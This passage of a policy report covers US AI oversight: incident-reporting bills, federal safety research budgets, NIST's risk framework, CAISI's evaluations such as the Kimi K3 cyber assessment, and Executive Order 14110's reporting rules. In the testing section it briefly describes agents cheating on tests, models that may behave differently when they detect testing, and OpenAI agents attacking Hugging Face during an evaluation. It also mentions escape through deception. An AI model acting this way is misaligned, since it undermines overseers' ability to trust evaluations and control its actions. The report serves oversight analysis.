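The crash-reporting and medical-device schemes do not require a developer to tell a federal agency when its coding agent deletes a company's software, because the agent causes no car crash and is not a medical device. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills, discussed later, would create reporting duties in the United States. In 2026, developers disclosed some serious incidents months after they happened.

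Several proposals would start with a voluntary national hub. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis and Representative Deborah Ross introduced bills in 2024 to establish or explore voluntary reporting at NIST. A hub would give developers, customers and researchers, who may each hold different evidence, one place to send reports. It could also forward reports to the right regulator, as the Coast Guard's National Response Center does for emergencies when it sends pollution reports to the environmental agency and railway accident reports to the railway regulator. Because reporting would be voluntary, developers could choose not to report.

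Ross's bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, covers vulnerabilities in AI systems as well as incidents. A vulnerability is a kind of flaw, and Wei and Heim explain how flaws, which exist before anything goes wrong, differ from incidents. A model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in a web page would be a flaw. An incident would occur if an agent read such a page and sent, or nearly sent, someone's files to a stranger. Outside researchers can find flaws by testing a model, so giving them a way to report what they find could prevent a first accident as well as repeats. Publishing a security flaw could help attackers, however, so the developer needs time to fix it first.

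Employees may know about dangers that researchers and customers cannot see. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would bar employers from retaliating against workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or serious dangers to public safety. A worker who lost a job for making such a report could complain to the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and back pay. The bill would protect warnings about some dangers that involve no violation of existing law, and much of the risk from advanced AI is of this kind. It would not require companies to report anything, so it complements a reporting duty but cannot replace one.

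### Trade secrets, lawsuits and too many reports

Developers have good reason to fear that incident reports would reveal trade secrets. Under the Standing General Order, companies can claim confidentiality for only three items, and they are told in advance that NHTSA intends to publish the rest. An AI reporting scheme could likewise protect training methods and model code while publishing what the system did and whom it harmed. Such exceptions can be too wide, however. The order lets companies withhold the written account of a crash, which is often the most useful part of the report.

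Companies' fear of lawsuits should be handled differently for serious harm and for near misses. For serious harm, companies can report the facts without admitting fault, as NHTSA's rules already allow. Those rules require a carmaker to report an alleged crash even if it disputes the allegation. For near misses, the law could limit the use of reports in enforcement, as it does in aviation. This protection should cover only the report, so that an injured person could still sue using other evidence. Broader immunity would let a company escape responsibility for its negligence by reporting it first.

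An agency could also receive more trivial reports than it can handle, particularly if users filed ordinary complaints through the system. Clear thresholds help. NHTSA estimates that its 2025 changes cut the time companies spend on the order from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, which costs the industry about $2.4 million in labour. Most reports take an NHTSA analyst about 15 minutes to review. At that pace, 9,574 reports would take roughly 2,400 hours, or a little more than one person's working year, although some take much longer. General-purpose AI has far more users and no event as clear as a crash, so its reporting threshold would need more care. Congress could begin by requiring reports of deaths, serious injuries and major property losses, and leave near misses to a voluntary channel with its own staff.

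## Public money for safety research

Since 2021 the federal government has paid for some research on how to prevent AI failures, mainly through the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The total is uncertain because the government's annual report on AI research spending has no separate line for safety. One NSF programme and one year of a DARPA programme together account for $30 million in planned or requested money, of which a private donor may have supplied $5 million.

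### What counts as safety research

In its 2023 call for research proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF called a system with machine-learning components safe if it would not behave in undesirable ways once in use. Undesirable behavior included "silent failures", such as reporting unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions. NSF would not fund research that made systems safer only as a side effect of making them more accurate, or research on securing them against adversaries.

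DARPA's best-documented programme in this field dealt with deception, the problem NSF had excluded. One example is the sticker attack on stop signs. A defence against such attacks may also help a car's software cope with a dirty or damaged sign, so there is a case for counting both programmes. But someone who cares only about accidents could reasonably leave DARPA's out.

The word "robustness" causes similar confusion. Arnold and Toner used it to mean coping with any abnormal input. In the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, it means withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China. An agency could therefore spend heavily on robustness without studying accidents.

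### The programmes

NSF planned to spend $10 million a year on its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in fiscal 2023 and 2024. It expected to make about nine awards a year, of up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. Only universities and certain nonprofit organisations could apply. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If the two-year total of $20 million includes that grant, the federal share was $15 million.

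The programme's central question was how to show that a system would stay safe in conditions its designers had never tested. NSF wanted researchers to define safety precisely and back their claims with experiments or mathematical proof. In the first round, it awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. A University of Virginia team planned to find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails and strengthen the software against them. Researchers at Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed stress tests for power systems that use machine learning, which might expose the kind of weakness behind Enercorp's fictional blackout. NSF's announcement describes the researchers' plans, so it does not show whether any system became safer.

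The Pentagon requested $10 million in fiscal 2024 for DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In December 2021, DARPA released a testbed, datasets and software tools from GARD for others to use in checking how well AI systems resist attack (DARPA, 2021). It also gave the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which can adapt them for military use.

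The $30 million excludes GARD's costs in other years and at least three related DARPA programmes. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's testing office, describes the programme of that name, which aimed to provide continual assurance that machines with learning components were safe and working correctly. Through ANSR, DARPA sought more trustworthy systems that combined machine learning with symbolic reasoning, in which software follows explicit rules. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes the most recent of the three, which brings together a "red team", a group that plays the attacker, to look for weaknesses in military AI. ANSR and Assured Autonomy are more closely related to accident prevention than SABER is.

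The National AI Research Resource pilot, which NSF leads, is meant to help the many academics who cannot afford the computing power that AI research requires. It began in January 2024 and was due to provide researchers with computing power, data, software and training for two years (Axios, 2024). NSF later announced an operations centre to expand on the pilot. Some of the pilot's users may study accidents, but its cost does not belong in a total for safety because it supports AI research of every kind.

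In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that DARPA, NSF and CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, give priority to safety research on interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control (keeping them under human direction) and robustness. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists a DARPA programme covering all three and a new national research strategy focused on interpretability. These are instructions to agencies and place no duty on developers.

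The plan provided no money for this work. In its January 2026 briefing, the House Science Committee cited an NSF funding opportunity of up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories, which the plan had also recommended, but listed no new funding for interpretability, control or robustness.

### Safety's share of federal AI research

The best source for overall spending is NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report from the programme that coordinates federal computing research. NITRD separates "core" AI research from "crosscut" research, which is mainly about another subject, such as robotics or health data. In fiscal 2024, agencies put $2,237.0 million into core research and $1,674.3 million into crosscut research, a total of $3,911.3 million.

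NSF planned to spend $10 million on its safety programme that year, and the Pentagon requested another $10 million for GARD. Dividing $20 million by $3,911.3 million gives a share of 0.51%, or about one dollar in every 200. The result depends on what counts as safety research:

| What counts as safety research | Amount, fiscal 2024 | Share of federal AI research |
|---|---:|---:|
| NSF's safety programme only | $10 million | 0.26% |
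| NSF's safety programme and GARD | $20 million | 0.51% |
| NSF's safety programme and all of DARPA's core AI research | $332.3 million | 8.5% |

The last row deliberately overstates DARPA's contribution, since much of the agency's AI research has other aims. Even if the cost estimates for DARPA's programmes are wrong, the combined share could not exceed 8.5%. The first two rows probably understate the true share, because they omit relevant work at other agencies and in NSF's ordinary grants. Each additional programme the size of GARD would add about a quarter of a percentage point.

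The share also depends on which total is used. The National Institutes of Health accounted for $1,270.1 million, nearly a third of all federal spending on AI research, and much of that went to health research that uses AI. If only core AI research is counted, the share for NSF's programme and GARD rises to 0.89%. That is still small, and Arnold and Toner's 2021 complaint that almost none of the money went to safety still largely holds.

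Private donors have sometimes spent similar amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records $14.5 million in recommended grants in April 2022, more than NSF awarded in its first round. These projects concerned alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

NSF has archived its call for safety proposals, whose final deadline was January 2024. New work at universities therefore depends largely on the agency's general budget, which the White House has tried to cut sharply.

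The president's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut federal funding for AI research by about a third, from an estimated $4.19 billion to $2.82 billion. NITRD says that part of the gap arises because agencies often spend more than the president requested. The proposal would also have cut NSF's computing research by 57%. Congress instead gave NSF as a whole $8.75 billion, 3% less than in 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

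The White House again tried to cut NSF's budget for fiscal 2027, requesting $3.96 billion, a 55% reduction. The request included $655.2 million for AI, also less than in 2025. NSF estimated that the share of applications it could fund would fall from 18% to 7%. The former director testified in 2021 that the agency could fund only half of the proposals that deserved support.

The same request would also increase funding for other AI work. NIST's AI budget would rise from $56 million to $73 million, mainly for evaluations at CAISI. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) also reports a proposal for $1.2 billion in AI supercomputers, 60 times the planned budget of NSF's entire safety programme. The House Appropriations Committee had approved all twelve of its annual spending bills by 24 June 2026 (EIN Presswire, *Committee Cliff Notes*, 2026), but committee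 approval does not release any money.

NSF needs people to choose and manage the grants that Congress funds, but the account that pays for its employees and support services fell 21%, from $448 million in fiscal 2025 to $355 million in fiscal 2026. In April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 serving members of the National Science Board, which governs the agency, and every seat was still empty in early July.

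At a congressional hearing reported by Scientific American, lawmakers asked the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. He said he did not know the details and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative". An August 2025 executive order already requires senior political appointees to review discretionary grants. A proposed White House rule would let appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which proposals receive money. Kratsios defended the proposed rule as necessary, while thousands of scientists opposed it.

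Bills in Congress could give some of this work a firmer legal basis. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills passed the House Science Committee in July. The committee's own list, in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, has ten, which it approved on 25 June. The most important for outside researchers is the CREATE AI Act, which would make the computing pilot permanent. The committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but Congress did not pass it. Two others, the LIFT AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act, would direct NSF money towards AI education.

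The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Members also added provisions on frontier AI safety and independent testing to the package, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026). None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Representative Jay Obernolte, who helped write the package, suggested combining them with other AI measures for a possible vote in December.

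### Should the public pay for it?

The economic argument for public funding is that safety research often benefits people who did not pay for it. If a developer spends $5 million finding a reliable way for a model to recognise unfamiliar conditions and then publishes the method, its competitors can use it for free. If it keeps the method secret, their customers remain at risk. Developers have reasons to make their own products safer, since they can lose customers and face lawsuits after accidents, but they have less reason to pay for general methods or for tests that might embarrass them. GARD's free testing tools are an example of what public money can provide.

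Governments, courts and customers also need experts who are independent of the companies they judge, and publicly funded research trains them. A director at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has argued that philanthropy, AI companies and government all underfund safety research. Schmidt Sciences has an interest in attracting other funders, and his statement does not establish how much funding would be enough.

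The case against relying on universities is that developers have the models, the computing power and the staff. NSF's smaller grants provided at most about $267,000 a year, which might support a few researchers but could not pay for training a leading model. Academics may also be unable to examine a commercial model's inner workings, however much money they have. On this view, government would do better to press developers to spend more on safety themselves.

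The examples in earlier sections give a rough idea of what people outside AI companies can contribute to safety research. Researchers based mainly at universities developed the stop-sign attack, a nonprofit organisation runs the AI Incident Database, and Hoffmann's study of how AI causes harm came from a university policy centre. But DeepMind's safety team devised the classification of failures that Arnold and Toner used, and researchers at OpenAI reported the case of the burning boat. Outsiders have done well when they could study a physical system, a product already in use or a public record. Companies have an advantage when the research requires training a powerful model or seeing inside one. These are only a handful of cases, and they do not show what outsiders could have done with better access.

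Only two of the 11 projects in NSF's first awards were mainly about systems that generate text or other content. Most of the rest dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or methods of automated control. This research is valuable because accidents can happen in all these settings, but this focus leaves much of the work on advanced general-purpose models to their developers.

Public money could reduce that dependence by giving academics comparable models to study. The computing pilot provides processing power but not access to companies' private models. NSF is also contributing $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chipmaker NVIDIA, to a set of open models that the Allen Institute for AI is building for scientific research. Safety researchers could examine those models without a developer's permission, but their findings would help prevent accidents with commercial systems only if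 the open models fail in the same ways.

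## Standards and testing capacity, from 2023

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that Congress had ordered two years earlier. Ten months later the Biden administration set up a centre at NIST to test advanced models. The framework provides a common way to describe AI risks, and the centre can test for some of them. Together they supply part of what Arnold and Toner found missing in 2021.

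### The Risk Management Framework

The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can apply it. The Arkansas home-care algorithm is a useful case to try it on, although the state adopted that software years before the framework existed.

*Govern* covers rules and responsibilities. Before buying the software, the Arkansas agency would name an official who is accountable for its errors, decide who may suspend it, and require a contract that lets the state inspect the vendor's work.

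Under *map*, the agency would describe where the system will operate and whom it could hurt. Staff would list patients' conditions, including diabetes and cerebral palsy, and ask what happens to someone who gets too few hours of care. They might conclude at this stage that an algorithm should not make the decision.

*Measure* means testing. The agency could run several hundred old cases through the software and compare the hours it allots with those a nurse would allot. It could then break the errors down by diagnosis, since the overall average could look acceptable even if patients with one condition fared badly. Testing should continue after launch because the software and the patients both change.

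Under *manage*, the agency would then rank the problems, have the vendor correct the worst, send the affected patients back to a nurse for assessment, and keep a plan for switching the software off.

Anyone who followed these steps would probably have found the Arkansas error. But the framework has no pass mark. One agency could reject an error rate of 5% while another accepted the 19% seen in Arkansas, and both could truthfully say they had used the framework. NIST left that judgement to each organisation, which is understandable in guidance meant for music recommendations as well as medical care. The framework also carries no inspections or penalties, so a vendor can ignore it unless a customer or legislature requires its use.

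The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the House Science Committee. That revision could leave the four functions unchanged. But if NIST also cut its advice on checking error rates for each group, agencies could miss faults like the one in Arkansas.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

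NIST's test centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its job was to assess AI risks and publish safety benchmarks, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute's first agreements for access to models, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 29 August 2024, according to the online reference site EA Crux Project. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

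The institute was created as a result of a Biden executive order and continued to operate after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had never had the power to impose limits.

The centre's mission changed more than its legal position did. CAISI became the AI industry's main contact in government for testing and research. It evaluates American and foreign systems, looks for hidden "backdoors" in the foreign ones, and helps companies write voluntary standards. It also represents American interests against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. According to the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*,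 its national security evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Those are mainly risks of misuse. Officials can still learn something about accidents by testing for them, since an agent that can break into a network when told to might also do so unprompted, and a test of its skill indicates how much damage it could do. But tests for weapons risks would not reveal a flawed home-care formula. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list five priorities for CAISI. Two concern the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, one is competition with China, and one is protecting American AI from adversaries. Accident prevention could fit under the fifth, "secure deployment".

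In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated to suit its new mission. The agreements allow government evaluators to test models before and after release, and in classified settings (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so that evaluators could see what the underlying model could do. The executive order of June 2026, covered later, brought the security agencies into such testing.

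CAISI has also worked on how agencies choose AI. Under a March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, CAISI is to supply guidelines for testing AI before use and tools for measuring its performance afterwards (Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). The General Services Administration did not respond when a reporter asked whether it would publish the results, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

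In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with Trump's order on vocabulary. Its tasks are nearly the same as in 2025. Most of its published work is under the older name, CAISI.

### Budget, staff and independence

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At a House hearing in July, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed it could use more. He said the experts it needs could easily earn more at private companies. In a recruitment notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, NIST invokes a power to hire directly because of "a severe shortage of candidates". The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)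 calls the centre "tiny".

No statute establishes CAISI. Lutnick gave it a new name and mission by announcement, and a later secretary could do the same or close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would establish it in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum in committee, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported the amendment.

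According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would create a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models and would ban software meant to bypass their safety controls.

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

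Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and more money. The worry about politics has some basis. When CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, NIST issued it with a statement from Lutnick that "American AI dominates". An office that promotes American AI has an awkward job when it tests American AI. On the other hand, CAISI does give Chinese developers credit. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it judged that company's model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.)

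The more pressing concern is that CAISI suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. By August members of Congress were asking why. It has continued to publish methods and guidance. In October its partner Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A month later the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. Such guidance is useful to other testers, but the public cannot learn from it how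 any particular model performed.

### Standards for AI agents

Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, such as writing and running code or buying things online. They are harder to test than chatbots because an agent can make serious mistakes on the way to a good result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent testing, gave the Associated Press the example of booking a flight. A test that checks only the final booking would pass an agent that made a huge mistake first, perhaps by buying and cancelling three other tickets. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task this simple.

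CAISI began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to promote agents that are secure and can work with each other's systems. Any resulting standards will be voluntary. The Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed by Representative Josh Gottheimer, would direct NIST to develop and maintain standards for organisations that use agents. These standards would have to include several layers of security, so that one failed safeguard does not leave an agent unchecked. Crowell & Moring expect the incoming Congress to take up cybersecurity bills of this kind after the year's breaches by AI agents.

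A security standard would address only some agent accidents. It could limit which files an agent may open and require a person to approve payments, but it could not easily prevent an agent from misunderstanding a request and doing the wrong thing with the permissions it has.

### The evaluation of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier and planned to make open-weight by 27 July. The two institutes tested only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and they called their findings preliminary in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

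The evaluators began with ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks. Each gives the model a known software flaw and requires it to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that CAISI had evaluated earlier that month, scored 24.4%, The Decoder reported. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which gives the attacker full control of the target, while the American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks.

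The evaluators then tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They made the network deliberately vulnerable and gave the model initial access. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed.

CAISI and AISI concluded that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest American models in both tests. That conclusion looks sound for ExploitBench, where the gap is very wide. In the network test, Kimi K3 completed a long attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes succeed, but ten attempts are too few to say how often. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%.

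The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. These are on in the versions that customers use, so an ordinary attacker would have trouble getting the full 76.2% performance. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, as NIST (2026) warned in its summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment. The difference in danger to the public is therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest. Outsiders cannot check the comparison in detail because the institutes did not name the American models, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

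The evaluation also did not test whether Kimi K3 would attack a network that nobody had told it to attack, which is the most important question for accidents. Its conclusion will not hold for long. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of an American model from February, a four-month lead that gives defenders little time to prepare.

### Comparison with the British institute

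The UK's AISI, which helped to build and run these tests, has far more money than CAISI. CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press, which implies that AISI has around $80 million a year. Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States has the most models to test but spends much less than the UK on testing them.

Britain has also been more open about American models. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, it used 95 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and published the result beside those of named rivals. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Kimi K3 assessment did not name its comparison models, so a customer or a member of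 Congress could learn more about GPT-5.5 from the British government.

CAISI's advantage is that it can use secret information and work in classified settings with TRAINS, a task force of experts from across the US government. This matters for nuclear or biological questions whose details should not be published. Neither institute can compel a developer to submit a model, so both depend on good relations with the companies they test. More money would let CAISI run more tests, but it would not remove that dependence.

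### What testing can and cannot prove

One clear success in a test proves that a model can do something dangerous, but proving that a model is safe is much harder. If an agent completes 1,000 trial tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still, statistically, be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a million tasks a day would result in about 3,000 serious failures daily. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by running more trials, but the calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and they often don't. AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

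NIST has made a similar point about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. In draft guidance from January 2026, it said that automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, stable and easy to check (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). They work less well when people take part or conditions keep changing, as in most settings where accidents happen. A later NIST publication distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general, which can differ (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). A developer that advertises the fixed score may therefore overstate how well its model will do for customers.

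A model can also do well on a test by recalling answers from its training data. Scale kept the DualChem questions private to prevent this, and NIST's newer programme for blind testing has the same purpose, though it began with image analysis, including for quantum science (Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Agents can also cheat, for instance by finding a solution online when the test is meant to show whether they can work it out. In December 2025, according to NIST, CAISI described how agents cheat and how it uses AI tools to search the records of each test for signs of cheating.

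A harder problem would arise if a model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently as a result. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to recognise laboratory conditions. An AI model might learn to do this in training without anyone intending it, if developers reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Reading the records would help less here, because a model that behaved well throughout would leave nothing suspicious in them. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and compare a model's behaviour in them with its behaviour in ordinary use, but neither method can rule the problem out. Private verifiers, which some bills would license, would face the same problem.

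The timing of tests creates other gaps. A developer may update a model after release, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards, and an evaluation of the earlier version is little evidence of how the changed system will behave. A government test just before launch would also come too late to prevent damage during a developer's own testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during one of OpenAI's evaluations.

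Defenders of testing can reasonably answer the problem of timing by proposing repeated tests. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow tests after release, and developers could also let evaluators test models that are still used only internally. Running the same tests on each new version would at least show whether it had become worse. With $10 million a year, though, CAISI could follow only a few models and a few dangers.

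In 2026 NIST published a review of current practice in monitoring AI systems after deployment and its difficulties. Monitoring can catch failures that testers did not anticipate, including those of a model that behaves well only during testing. For example, a hospital could compare an AI system's readings of scans with later diagnoses, and a company could log every action of a coding agent and have a person review the unusual ones. But monitoring often finds a fault only after it has harmed someone, and it helps other users only if the company shares what it finds, which developers of general-purpose models are not required to do.

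## The 2023 executive order, its repeal, and the rules for agencies' own AI

CAISI can test a model only with the developer's consent. Under Executive Order 14110, however, the White House claimed the power to make developers report the results of their own tests. Joe Biden signed the order in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Trump administration kept rules from the same period on how federal agencies use AI, but loosened them.

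### The commitments of July 2023

The Biden administration began with voluntary promises from AI companies. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI told the White House that they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased models from theft, and let outsiders report flaws. Eight more companies joined that September.

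The promises on testing covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. Each company chose its own outside testers, and no federal office checked the results. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on much the same issues took effect. Congress has passed no such law, and the September 2026 accord is also voluntary.

### What the order required of developers

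Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order placed more than 100 requirements on federal agencies, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. One of them led to the AI Safety Institute. Only a few provisions were meant to apply to private companies, and the most important was a duty to report.

The text, in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose this duty on companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These were large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Developers had to keep the government informed about:

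- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its output, and how they guarded them;
- how the model performed when red teams tried to make it fail, and what the company did about the results.

The order gave three examples of dangerous abilities. The first two, helping people make weapons and automating cyberattacks, mainly concern misuse, while the third, escaping human control through deception, is closer to an accident. Until NIST published guidance on red-teaming, companies also had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could copy itself.

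The 2023 order did not require models to pass a test or give any official the power to delay a release. In the early months, a company that had run no red-team tests had no results to report. The government would still have learned about large models during training, when a private warning might have helped.

The order also required Commerce to collect the location and capacity of large computing clusters, and to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models. The Department of Homeland Security had to incorporate NIST's voluntary framework into its safety guidelines for power grids and other critical infrastructure. White House officials would then coordinate steps to make parts of those guidelines mandatory. If agencies had completed these steps, some of NIST's advice would have become binding in the industries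 where accidents can do the most damage.

### The Defense Production Act and the proposed rule

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure goods and services for national defence. The Act also lets the government collect information from industry, and Commerce has long used it to survey the suppliers the armed forces depend on.

Commerce tested its questions in a pilot survey in 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security released a proposed rule on 9 September, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024). Developers would have reported every quarter on any training or computing cluster above set thresholds. Companies already in the scheme would have had to confirm when they had nothing to report for a quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting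 Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a summary in a database of AI policy. The reports would have covered the security of model weights and the results of red-team tests, according to the law firm Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024).

Some supporters of the rule wanted it to require more. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for fuller reports on red-teaming and a confidential channel for employees. Without that channel, officials would have depended on each developer's account of its own tests, and employees were the people most likely to know what the account left out.

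Commerce never finished the rule.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own test for which models to cover, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Engineers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives six in total. (Some models use only part of the network for each token, and the formula then counts only the parameters in use.)

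Take a model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

This model is just over the threshold, so its developer would have to report. If it were trained on 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 0.96 × 10^26 and the developer would not have to report under this test, although the two models would probably behave almost identically.

The order's threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second, matches this figure. A cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days at full speed. A real training run is less efficient, and at 40% of full speed it would take about 29 days.

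Compute is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. An inspector can independently check the figure using the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Officials do not have to settle what makes a model dangerous before deciding who must report, and small companies and universities can be confident that the reporting duty does not apply to them.

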